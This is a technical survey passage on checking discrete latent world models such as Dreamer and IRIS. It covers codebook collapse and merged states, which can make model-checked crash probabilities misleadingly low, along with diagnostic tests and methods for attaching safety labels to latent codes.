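Mitrea's finding favours the second latent, which has about $10^{23}$ times as many codes. Another option is to use many binary variables, since 40 of them have only $2^{40}$ values. But Mitrea did not go below eight classes, and DreamerV2 did worse when Hafner and colleagues replaced its categorical latents with a larger number of binary ones.

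A code that is too small also loses information that a safety property may need. With 16 tokens per frame, the IRIS autoencoder often erased the player from the game Alien, changed colours and misplaced rewards. With 64 tokens, it reconstructed the frame properly, and scores rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in BankHeist. But 64 tokens can take $2^{576}$ values per frame. A finite MDP built on the 16-token codes would be smaller, but in frames where the player has been erased, nobody could tell from the code whether the player is about to be hit.

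### The return to continuous latents

Dreamer, the best-known line of discrete world models, has meanwhile moved away from discrete latents. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which compresses video into continuous representations. A transformer produces the next frame's representation by starting from random noise and removing the noise in four passes, using the earlier frames and actions as context. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its full state is a window of real-valued vectors, so a model checker has no discrete codes to enumerate.

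Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, gives part of the reason for using continuous latents. Several discrete tokens per image capture visual detail well and suit a transformer, but generating them one after another is slow. Dreamer 4 avoids this delay by generating a whole grid of continuous values together. Kim's model, trained on 26 Atari games, also uses continuous latents.

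Other work from 2026 builds on the Dreamer 4 design. *CausalDreamer* (2026) starts from a 350-million-parameter model that follows Dreamer 4's architecture and training recipe. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) uses a similar model as a strong baseline, with the continuous latents of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Discrete codes are still used, but in models for simulated robots, such as DCWM (2025), and for small puzzles, such as the bit-vector models for the 8-puzzle (2026). Checking a model of the Dreamer 4 type first requires adding a discretisation, because its training does not provide one.

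In the table below, "finite" refers to the state set under exact real arithmetic, and all counts are nominal.

| Model | Full state | Finite? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | code and 600 recurrent numbers | no | $2^{160} \approx 10^{48}$ codes |
| DreamerV3, default size | code and 8,192 recurrent numbers | no | $2^{192} \approx 10^{58}$ codes, if it has 32 latent factors |
| VQ-VAE model of Robine and colleagues | 6 × 6 code and convolutional LSTM memory | no | $2^{252} \approx 10^{76}$ codes |
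| IRIS | 20 frames of tokens and the actions between them | yes | $2^{2880} \approx 10^{867}$, times the actions |
| $\Delta$-IRIS | past frames, codes and actions, partly as continuous summaries | no | $2^{40} \approx 10^{12}$ codes per frame |
| DCWM, sampled codes | code | yes, but with continuous actions | $15^{512} \approx 10^{602}$ |
| DCWM, averaged codes in the planner | point between codes | no | infinite |
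| Mitrea's model without memory | code | yes | $2^{24} \approx 10^7$ to $40^{40} \approx 10^{64}$ |
| Dreamer 4 | window of continuous vectors and actions | no | infinite |

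## Detecting codebook collapse and merged states

Codebook collapse means that training ends with far fewer codes in use than the world model's architecture allows, or with a few codes representing nearly all the data. Fewer codes make a smaller finite MDP, which is easier to model-check, but the MDP may be small because the encoder gives one code to situations with different futures. The model checker then computes a correct answer about an MDP that misrepresents those situations.

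### How a code vector dies

In a VQ-VAE, the codebook loss moves only the code vectors that win the nearest-neighbour lookup for some input in the current training batch. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, work out how this leaves codes unused. Suppose that each batch is a single image:

1. The encoder maps image A to a vector, and the nearest code vector, $c_1$, wins.
2. The codebook loss pulls $c_1$ towards the vector for A. All other code vectors stay where they are.
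3. The straight-through gradient changes the encoder's weights. All images share these weights, so the vector for image B moves too, although B was not in the batch.
4. The vector for B may now lie closer to some other code vector than to its old one, $c_2$. If $c_2$ has no other inputs, it stops winning and gets no more gradient, while the encoder's outputs drift further away from it.

Larger batches help because inputs are assigned to more codes in each step. If every batch contained the whole data set, each step would update every code with an input assigned to it.

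*NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that dead codes also make further deaths more likely. The surviving code vectors have to cover more ground, so the typical distance between an encoder output and its code vector grows. This makes the gradient that the straight-through estimator copies between them less accurate. Inaccurate gradients make the encoder's outputs shift more, so more codes fail to keep up with them and go unused.

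### How a categorical latent loses its content

Categorical latents have no code vectors that could fall behind. In the Dreamer models, the risk comes from the part of the loss that makes codes predictable. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution $q$ and the predictor's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z \mid h_t, x_t)\, \log \frac{q(z \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)} .$$

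Only the encoder receives the current image $x_t$. A better predictor lowers this loss, but so does an encoder that ignores the image. If the encoder always outputs the same class, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues describe this as a degenerate solution, in which the dynamics are trivial to predict and the code lacks information about the input. It is usually called posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution is known in statistics as the posterior. The loss terms for reconstructing the image and predicting rewards and episode ends counteract it.

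In the extreme case of a model without memory, the finite MDP has one state that loops to itself. A checker would immediately return a crash probability of 0 or 1, depending on that state's label.

A categorical latent can also collapse while still using every class. If the encoder gives each of 32 classes the same probability for every image, the sampled codes vary from frame to frame and all 32 classes appear equally often, but the code contains no information about the image.

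### Utilization and perplexity

Let $K$ be the number of codes and $p_k$ the share of observations that the encoder assigns to code $k$. Two standard measures are

$$\text{utilization} = \frac{\text{number of codes with } p_k > 0}{K}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where codes with $p_k = 0$ add nothing to the sum. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of codes. It equals $K$ if all codes are equally common and 1 if a single code takes everything.

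Dead codes lower the utilization, but uneven use may not. Take four codes and 1,000 frames, of which 997 get the first code and one each gets the others. Utilization is 100%. The sum in the exponent is

$$0.997 \times 0.0030 + 3 \times 0.001 \times 6.908 \approx 0.0237,$$

so the perplexity is $e^{0.0237} \approx 1.02$, out of a possible 4. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, give a similar example with ten codes, and recommend reporting both numbers because neither is enough alone.

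Utilization was misleading in one reported comparison, where two methods each trained a codebook of 8,192 entries on identical encoder outputs. Moving-average updates reached a utilization of 99.8% and a perplexity of about 2,500. An online clustering method reached only 73.9% utilization, but its perplexity was higher, at about 3,590, and its average quantization error was lower, at 0.269 compared with 0.312.

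Low perplexity is a reason to look more closely, but it can be harmless. A careful robot spends nearly all its time in "clear", so a perfect encoder, with one code for each of the robot's four states, could well produce counts of 997, 1, 1 and 1. An encoder that puts most near-edge frames into the code for "clear" could produce the same counts. Distinguishing the two cases requires examining the frames assigned to the dominant code.

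Both measures apply to one latent factor at a time. A frame in IRIS has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible codes, so the utilization of whole codes is practically zero for any data set, even when the codebook has not collapsed. But measuring each factor separately can miss duplication between factors. If all 64 bits of a code are copies of one fair bit, each bit has a utilization of 100% and a perplexity of 2, the maximum, but the code as a whole takes only two values.

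### Many codes in few dimensions

This kind of duplication also occurs in vector codebooks, where it is called dimensional collapse. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, measure it by the effective dimension, the smallest number of principal components that together account for 99% of the variance. (Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most, in descending order.) They trained WavTokenizer, which turns speech into tokens, with 512 latent dimensions and 4,096 codes. Every code was in use, but the effective dimension was 4.

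WavTokenizer is not a world model: it has no actions and its job is to compress and rebuild sound. But it uses the same kind of quantizer as many world models, and the explanation that Zhao and colleagues offer has nothing to do with sound. They analysed a simplified case with linear networks and normally distributed data. Without a quantizer, such a network learns the directions of variation in its data one after another, the strongest first. A codebook with $K$ entries can transmit at most $\log_2 K$ bits per vector, and the error is smallest if the strong directions get these bits. A threshold $D^\star$ separates the directions that get bits from those that do not:

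$$\sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\lambda_j}{D^\star}\Big) = \log_2 K ,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the encoder's output in direction $j$. A direction with $\lambda_j$ below $D^\star$ gets nothing, so differences along it do not affect the code.

For example, suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, and there are four codes. Four codes give a budget of 2 bits, which puts the threshold $D^\star$ at $1/16$. The weaker direction's variance is below this threshold, so the codes don't represent that direction. Lowering $D^\star$ below 0.01 would take more than ten codes.

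Training makes this worse because the threshold rises as the strong directions grow. It passes the weak directions early, while they are still small, and they then get no training signal and stop growing. A simulation with 64 directions ended at an effective dimension of 3, 4 and 5 for budgets of 10, 14 and 18 bits, respectively. In a robot's camera image, the distance to a ledge could easily be a weak direction, since a change in that distance may alter only a few pixels.

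A low effective dimension is not always harmful. With 4,096 codes, a training method that raised WavTokenizer's effective dimension from 4 to 11 slightly lowered two measures of speech quality. The extra dimensions helped only with larger codebooks.

*Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where crowded codes merge distinct inputs. The artificial data set had ten separate clusters of 1,000 points each. When quantization was active from the start of training, the code vectors crowded into a small region and the reconstructions fell onto fewer than ten clusters. Pretraining the encoder without a quantizer spread the code vectors out and brought the reconstructions closer to the original distribution.

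In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) prove that under mild conditions a quantizer with the smallest possible average error uses all its codes, but a quantizer that uses all its codes can still have a much larger error than necessary. They conclude that training should aim for low error. Low average error may still not be enough for safety, because a situation that makes up one frame in 10,000 has a weight of only one in 10,000, however dangerous it is.

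### What merging does to the crash probability

The robot at the ledge shows how a merged state can produce a reassuring number. Suppose that the encoder gives "clear" and "near edge" the same code, M, and that "goal" and "crash" have codes of their own. Someone estimates the transitions from 1,000 recorded runs that start in "clear" and always go on. With the robot's true probabilities, the expected counts are:

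| State before "go" | Steps | To goal | To near edge | To crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| near edge | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| both together, as code M | 1,100 | 950 | 100 (stays in M) | 50 |

The finite MDP has only the last row. Its crash probability $x$ from M satisfies

$$x = \frac{50}{1100} + \frac{100}{1100}\, x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{50}{1000} = 0.05 .$$

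This is the correct maximum from "clear", so a test that compares the two at the start of a run does not detect the error. But M also stands for "near edge", where the true maximum is 0.5. If the robot starts there, or a controller consults the MDP after the robot has arrived there, the figure is too low by a factor of ten. Codebook utilization does not reveal the merge either, because all three codes are in use.

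The merged MDP also loses the safe way past the ledge. The action "back" leads from "near edge" to "clear", but both states are merged into M, so the action leaves the robot in M. The highest probability of reaching the goal in the merged MDP is 0.95, although a robot that always backs away from the edge reaches the goal with probability 1.

Even the agreement at the start was luck, since it depended on how the robot behaved in the recordings. Suppose the robot backs away half the time when it is near the edge. In 950 such runs it goes on 1,000 times from "clear" and 50 times from "near edge". For M, this means 1,050 steps: 925 to the goal, 100 that stay in M, and 25 crashes. The equation now gives

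$$x = \frac{25}{925 + 25} \approx 0.026 .$$

The true maximum from "clear" is still 0.05, so a requirement of at most 0.03 would pass in the merged MDP but fail in reality. With separate codes, the same recordings give the right answer. Of the 50 steps onward from "near edge", 25 ended in a crash, which gives a crash probability of 0.5 from "near edge" and a maximum of 0.05 from "clear".

In both cases the merged MDP only returns the share of recorded runs that crashed (50 of 1,000 and 25 of 950). Model checking is supposed to find the worst policy, even if nobody has tried it, but it can't if the choice that matters happens inside a single code.

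### Keeping a codebook alive

Most remedies for codebook collapse in vector quantizers come from work on compressing images and speech. The simplest is a code reset, which replaces a rarely used code vector with a current encoder output. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues tested resets on VQGAN, an image model built around a VQ-VAE, with 20,000 images and 16,384 codes. They also tested a warm-up, in which the network trains as an ordinary autoencoder before the quantizer is switched on. All versions trained for 100,000 steps, including any warm-up.

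| Training | Codes in use | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 8.0% | 2 |
| with resets | 99.9% | 3 |
| with resets after 40,000 warm-up steps | 99.8% | 17 |

Resets fixed the dead codes but left the dimensional collapse almost unchanged. This makes sense because a reset places the code vector among the existing encoder outputs, which already lie in a few dimensions. With 65,536 codes, though, resets alone raised utilization only to 47%. To choose the length of the warm-up, Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the effective dimension and switching on the quantizer when that dimension stops rising.

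Moving averages, which keep each code vector near the mean of its recent inputs, help less because a code with no inputs has nothing to average. In a test on photographs of faces with 16,384 codes, Fang and colleagues found that plain training used 3.8% of the codes and moving averages used 14.0%. With 100,000 codes, the figures were 0.6% and 2.7%. Their method, which adds a loss term that matches the mean and covariance of the code vectors to those of the encoder outputs, used 100% at both sizes. But it places code vectors where the data are dense, so it gives no special protection to rare situations.

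Reparameterized codebooks address the cause of dead codes more directly. The program keeps a fixed list of base vectors and passes them all through one trainable function to get the code vectors. A gradient for the winning code changes the function, which moves every code vector, including the losing ones. SimVQ uses a linear function. Lu, Koyun and colleagues object that a linear function restricts where the code vectors can go. In one dimension, for instance, it can only stretch or shrink the fixed list. They use a small transformer instead.

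*NSVQ* compares several methods on ImageNet with about 65,000 codes. The last column is a distance between the statistics of original and reconstructed images, so lower is better.

| Method | Codes in use | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| plain VQGAN | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| moving averages | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| lookup in 8 dimensions | 100% | 2.63 |
| finite scalar quantization | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 |
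| NSVQ | 100% | 2.10 |

The method with the 8-dimensional lookup used only 1.4% of its codes when tested with a 128-dimensional lookup instead. NSVQ moves nearby unselected codes along with the encoder's outputs and resets dead codes. It freezes the encoder after ten epochs without improvement in the commitment loss, which stops the outputs from drifting. Finite scalar quantization rounds to a fixed grid, so it has no code vectors that could fall behind the encoder.

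Four of these methods, including NSVQ, use all their codes, yet their reconstruction distances range from 2.10 to 2.80. None of these experiments tests whether two situations with different futures share a code. Rounding to a fixed grid, for example, still merges any two situations that the encoder places in the same cell.

### KL balancing and free bits in Dreamer

DreamerV2 introduced KL balancing to protect its categorical latents. The KL loss pulls the predictor towards the encoder and the encoder towards the predictor, but early in training the predictor is poor, so pulling the encoder towards it helps little. DreamerV2 therefore splits the loss into two copies and uses stop-gradients so that one copy, with weight 0.8, trains only the predictor and the other, with weight 0.2, trains only the encoder.

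DreamerV3 changes these weights to 1 and 0.1 and adds free bits. Each copy of the loss becomes

$$\max\big(1,\; \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p]\big),$$

measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 1 nat the loss is constant and has no gradient, so the encoder gains nothing by making an already predictable code still more predictable.

This protection is weakest for surprising events. Suppose that the robot's predictor correctly expects "near edge" with probability 0.1 and that the encoder recognises both situations with certainty. The KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ nats when the robot stays clear and $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ nats when it ends up near the edge. Only the second value exceeds the free allowance of 1 nat. The encoder would save $0.1 \times (2.3 - 1) = 0.13$ on each near-edge frame by giving both situations the same code. The added reconstruction loss will normally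 outweigh such a small saving if the two situations look clearly different, but it may not if they differ by only a few faint pixels.

The evidence that these techniques work is indirect because it comes from agents' scores. Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that the KL objective contributed most to performance. They also found that the agent depends mainly on the reconstruction loss and much less on predicting rewards and values. However, an agent can score well with a code that merges two situations, as long as the difference between them rarely affects the reward.

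### A bit-vector world model trained without a decoder

*Discrete World Models via Regularization* directly measures collapse in a world model. Its method, DWMR, has no decoder, so its loss function must keep the code informative without a reconstruction term. The encoder outputs a probability for each of $K$ bits and rounds it to 0 or 1. A predictor maps the current bits and the action to the next bits. The model has no memory, so the bits are the full state.

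The loss is a weighted sum of five terms. Below, $p_{nk}$ is the encoder's probability that bit $k$ is 1 for observation $n$ in a training batch, and $\tilde p_{nk}$ is that probability standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch, separately for each bit.

- The prediction term is the cross-entropy between the predicted bits and the bits of the next observation.
- The variance term is $\frac1K \sum_k \max(0, \gamma - \sigma_k)$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of bit $k$ over the batch. A fair bit has a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\gamma$ is slightly lower. A constant bit gets the full penalty.
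- The correlation term is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of different bits, which penalises bits that copy each other.
- The coskewness term is the average of $\big|\mathbb{E}_n[\tilde p_{ni}\, \tilde p_{nj}\, \tilde p_{nk}]\big|$ over all triples of different bits.
- The locality term is $\mathbb{E}_n\big[\max(0, |d_n - m| - w)^2\big]$, where $d_n$ estimates the share of bits that flip in one step. The constants $m$ and $w$ are the middle and half-width of an allowed window, for example one to six bits.

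The coskewness term detects redundancy among three bits that pairwise correlations don't show. For example, if the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ, every pair can be uncorrelated even though the three bits together take only four of their eight possible values.

Each training batch has two steps. The first updates only the predictor, using hard bits as inputs, and the second updates the encoder and predictor together, using the probabilities. The target bits come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which makes training steadier.

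One test of DWMR was the 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, using 64 bits and 30,000 training transitions. The other was IceSlider, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the border. For IceSlider, DWMR used 192 bits and 40,000 transitions. To see what the bits contain, the researchers froze the trained model and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the content of each cell from the bits alone. They also applied the probe to the bits the model predicted one step ahead.

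On noise-free IceSlider boards, the probe's F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, was 99 for DWMR and between 92 and 96 for three models trained with decoders. DWMR also beat these models on the 8-puzzle. Adding a decoder to DWMR improved its results further in some settings.

The ablation on the 8-puzzle measured how often the probe named a cell correctly, averaged over ten training runs:

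| Version | Encoded | One step ahead | Encoded, noisy images | One step ahead, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full DWMR | 93% | 86% | 95% | 83% |
| no variance term | 12% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| no correlation term | 42% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| no coskewness term | 56% | 53% | 67% | 60% |
| no locality term | 89% | 82% | 38% | 33% |
| no slow copy of the encoder | 87% | 81% | 93% | 79% |

A cell can hold nine things, so guessing is right about 11% of the time. Without the variance term, the code contained almost no information about the board. The prediction loss could not have revealed this, because a constant code is perfectly predictable. Without the correlation or coskewness term, the bits still varied but left out much of the board, which resembles dimensional collapse.

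Training on hard bits made a smaller difference. When predicting one step ahead, the two-step scheme reached 86% on clean images and 83% on noisy ones, compared with 80% and 74% for a version whose predictor trained only on probabilities.

Even the full model is less accurate than model checking would require. If errors in different cells were independent, 93% accuracy per cell would mean the probe gets all nine cells right on only about $0.93^9 \approx 52\%$ of boards, and on about 26% one step ahead. The true figures may differ, since confusing two tiles produces two errors. The bits may also hold information that a linear probe can't extract.

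The variance term is also risky in safety applications because it favours bits that are 1 about half the time. A bit that means "crash" and is 1 in 1% of frames has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and gets most of the full penalty. The 8-puzzle does not expose this problem, because a random walk visits all its reachable boards about equally often. The encoder could still express a rare event as a combination of several balanced bits, but neither game tests that. Both games are also fully observable and deterministic apart from image noise.

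### Tests to run before checking

The following tests require only the trained model and recordings not used in training. If the encoder samples its codes, tests 1 and 3 also require a fixed rule for choosing a code, as does counting the codes in use.

1. For each latent factor, compute utilization, perplexity and the share of the most common value. Look at a sample of frames behind any value that takes most of the data.
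2. For encoders that output probabilities, compute the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. The result is the information that a factor holds about the input. It is zero both for a constant factor and for one that is uniformly random for every image.
3. Look for duplication between factors. For bits, compute the pairwise correlations and the three-way products above. For a VQ-VAE, compute the effective dimension of the encoder's outputs.
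4. Check whether the code before the current one helps to predict the next one. If it does, the current code is not a full state.

Test 4 would have exposed the merged states in the robot example. In the 1,000 runs that always go on, the first "go" from M never led to a crash, but a "go" from M immediately after another M led to a crash in 50 of 100 cases. The merged MDP assigns both the same crash probability, $50/1100 \approx 0.045$.

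If a simulator or a human annotator can supply the true situation, a more direct test is to encode observations known to be safe or unsafe and list every code that contains both kinds. "Unsafe" has to include situations such as "near edge", where no crash has happened yet. With a simulator, one can find these situations by restarting from each observation, trying every action many times and counting the crashes. For the robot, "go" leads to an immediate crash in about half the trials from "near edge" and in none from "clear", so M would appear on the list. In a model with memory, the test has to group observations by whatever the finite MDP will use as its state, not by the code alone.

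If a code covers both safe and unsafe observations, no single row of transition probabilities can be right for both. Ordinary driving data may contain almost no unsafe observations, so finding no mixed codes in it is almost no evidence that there are none. If none of 300 independently collected unsafe observations shares a code with a safe one, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such observations do. With only 30, the limit is about 10%.

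## Attaching safety labels to latent codes

A model checker needs someone to supply the labelling $L$ before it can identify unsafe codes, even if the encoder maps safe and unsafe situations to different codes. For a property such as F crash, the labelling only has to mark the states in which a crash has happened. The checker computes how likely a crash is from the other states using the transitions, so "near edge" doesn't need a label.

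### Decoding the code and classifying the image

The most direct method is to turn the code back into an image and run an image classifier on it. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, used this method to measure the accuracy of their world models for Craftax-classic, a fast near-copy of Crafter. The game supplies 145 symbols that describe the true content of each image. They trained a convolutional network on 100,000 pairs of images and symbols, and it reached 99% accuracy on real images held out for validation. They then applied it to images from rollouts, where its predictions matched the true game less as the rollouts got longer. They attribute this to mistakes that accumulate in the world model. But the network was trained only on real images, so it may also misclassify generated ones, and the comparison doesn't show how much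 of the decline comes from each cause.

The decoder may also produce images that are impossible in the game. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) attached text labels, such as "The door is open," to decoded DreamerV2 states from small grid worlds. The labeling program determined the triangular player's direction from its pixels. It needed an extra label for a player facing a direction that doesn't exist in the game and another for a door in an unknown state. A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" would have to assign one of those labels to such images.

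This method assumes that the decoded image shows everything that matters for safety. When the 16-token IRIS autoencoder erased the player from Alien, a classifier would have found no player and therefore no collision. An invalid code can also decode to a normal-looking image. In *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) gave the IRIS decoder for Breakout 16 tokens that had never occurred in the recorded frames, and the decoded image still looked like a plausible frame, so a classifier would label such a code as readily as a real one.

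### Training a probe on the code

A probe like the one used to recover 8-puzzle boards from DWMR's bits can also predict a safety label. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier $\ell$ trained on latent states from observations labelled safe or unsafe. The failure set is then $\{z \mid \ell(z) < 0\}$. The classifier labels every code without decoding it, but its labels are extrapolations for codes unlike any in the training data.

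A probe can only find information that the encoder has kept. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on 10,000 frames per game from IRIS, using true positions from the game's memory. The probes were scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In Breakout, linear probes scored above 0.99 for the paddle's position and the score, 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and only 0.58 for its vertical position. A small neural network reached only 0.59 for the vertical position, so the linear probe's simplicity probably wasn't what limited the result. A label for "ball lost" depends on the vertical position, and an $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$ standard deviations. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball.

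If the sensors don't register the hazard, no labelling method can recover it from the code. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting it overheat. A probe on encoded colour images was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and on overheated frames, was only 62.6%. A probe could get that score by classifying every safe frame correctly and only a quarter of the overheated ones. With an infrared camera alone, balanced accuracy was 98.3%. In 20 trials, a safety filter built on the colour-only model failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time, and one that also used infrared never failed.

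Good labels don't guarantee good predictions. In a second task, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The probe on colour images recognised spills with 98.8% balanced accuracy. Yet the colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one, because the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a pushing task. Probe scores for four world models differed by less than 0.03 in $R^2$, but their planning success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

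Recordings may also contain no failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data did not include the robot entering the failure set, and warns that such a model can hallucinate there. A probe trained on the same data would have no unsafe examples to learn from.

### Using the reward or termination predictor

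Many world models already predict rewards and the end of an episode. In IRIS, both predictions depend on the tokens and actions in the whole window, including the latest action, so as labels they apply to a step rather than to a single frame's code. One way to use the end-of-episode prediction is to add a state called "ended" to the MDP. If the model predicts a 3% chance that the episode ends after "go", that action leads to "ended" with probability 0.03, and the other 0.97 is divided among the next codes. This avoids having to choose a threshold above which a step counts as ending the episode.

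But "ended" may not mean "unsafe". If the robot's episodes end both at the goal and in a crash, the maximum probability of reaching "ended" is 1, which doesn't show how likely a crash is. An episode can also continue after a violation, as when a car crosses a solid line and drives on.

A reward predictor can separate good endings from bad ones, provided the training rewards include the harm in question. Craftax-classic subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every point of damage the player takes. Dedieu and colleagues left damage and recovery out of the reward predictor's training target because this produced better agents. Anyone who used that predictor to label injuries would find none, even though the game's original reward includes damage.

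### Taking a vote among real observations

If labelled recordings exist, one can encode them and give each code the majority label of its observations. This assumes that codes rarely mix safe and unsafe cases and that each code has enough observations to make the majority label reliable.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how much safe and hazardous transitions mix in one navigation task. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appears at a random place. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block while being pushed or while braking afterward. Because the latents are continuous, the researchers grouped them into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins. Each pair of a cluster and a bin is a cell, which stands in for a code-action pair. Their measure, the overlap,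 is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

In the latent that the planner uses, 96–97% of safe transitions shared a cell with at least one recorded hazard. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded transitions, so if they were spread evenly over the cells, a majority vote would label every cell safe and miss all of them. Labeling a cell unsafe if it contains any hazard would catch them all, but it would also reject those safe transitions. Mootz and colleagues prove that no rule with one decision per cell can reject fewer safe transitions without accepting a recorded hazard.

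Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, leaving the overlap at 94–96%. A separate encoder trained only on the labels reduced it to 44–46%, but its codes could not simply replace the world model's, because the world model's transitions are defined on its own latent. The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 clusters, it fell to 84–86% for the planner's latent, perhaps partly because smaller cells contain fewer observations and so are less likely to include a hazard.

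A code that no recorded observation produces gets no votes. It can be labelled "unknown", and the checker can then run twice, counting unknown codes first as safe and then as crashes. Enlarging the set of crash states cannot lower the probability of reaching it, so if the other labels are right, the two results bracket the finite MDP's crash probability. But the bracket may be very wide, because a softmax predictor gives every code nonzero probability. If the unknown codes have a total probability of 0.001 at each step, a run of 1,000 steps enters at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$.

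### Whether single codes carry meaning

Labelling would be much easier if each codebook entry had a definite meaning, such as "ball here". A person could then inspect the 512 entries of an IRIS codebook instead of labelling combinations of 16 tokens. In a bachelor's thesis, Lu tested the weaker hypothesis that, for each attribute of an object, such as the ball's position, the tokens at some fixed set of the 16 positions determine its value.

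Lu trained IRIS on four Atari games, recorded 100 episodes of each, and read the objects' true attributes from the emulator's memory. Lu then used two methods to look for the positions that matter.

The clustering method compares frames that are alike in every relevant attribute but one, for example Breakout frames with the same paddle position and bricks but different ball positions. Even between such frames, the tokens differed at nearly every position. To filter out unimportant differences, Lu grouped similar codebook vectors into 25 to 37 clusters, depending on the game, and counted only changes between clusters. Token positions with many such changes count as relevant. To choose among clustering algorithms, Lu built an interactive tool that replaces the tokens of one frame with those of another, position by position, and displays the decoded image. Lu scored by eye whether changes between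 clusters matched visible changes in the object.

The other method trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on 80% of the frames to predict the attribute from the 16 tokens. In the remaining 20%, it shuffles the tokens at one position across frames and measures how much the prediction error grows. A large increase means the forest relied on that position.

The two methods mostly picked different positions (numbered 0 to 15):

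| Game and object | Clustering method | Random forest, all frames |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 |
| ChopperCommand, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| DemonAttack, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 |
| Pong, player's paddle | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 |
| Pong, opponent's paddle | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 |

The results overlap only in Pong. If the numbers run row by row over the 4 × 4 grid, positions 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, where the player's paddle moves, so these results make sense. But when Lu trained the forest only on the groups of matched frames, the result was position 1 for the same paddle.

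Lu has more confidence in the forest than in the clustering method, which depends on scoring by eye and on a number of clusters found by trial and error. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels also blurs small objects, so a token may change because the ball looks slightly different, even if it hasn't moved. The forest's results still don't prove the hypothesis, because a position can be important without being sufficient. Lu suggests training predictors on selected positions only, which would test sufficiency directly.

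Lu also replaced single tokens to see what changed in the image. In Breakout, putting token 191 at position 8 moved the paddle, and in some frames it altered the ball as well. The location and shape of the change depended on the other 15 tokens. In general, one codebook vector affected several places in the image, and changing one object required several vectors together. In IRIS, a label such as "ball lost" therefore has to be attached to a combination of all 16 tokens rather than to a single codebook entry, and there are $2^{144}$ combinations.

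This is compatible with the high probe scores for the paddle, since a probe can combine information from many parts of the representation. Zhang also shifted the transformer's internal activations along the directions the probes had found, and larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more. This suggests the model uses that information, though large shifts in almost any direction might have a similar effect.

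Dreamer's memory, its recurrent state, seems to be similarly spread out. In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand correlated DreamerV3's recurrent state with the materials visible in Crafter, such as wood and rock, and found that information about each material was spread over many variables. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which pushes most variables towards zero, concentrated the information about a material in a single variable but slightly lowered the agent's reward.

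Quantizing a trained continuous model doesn't automatically produce meaningful codes either. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached an eight-entry codebook to a frozen V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts hidden parts of a video in latent space. Using 48 short videos of five activities, Liu compared pairs of activities chosen to differ in grip, the shape of the main object or the timing of the motion.

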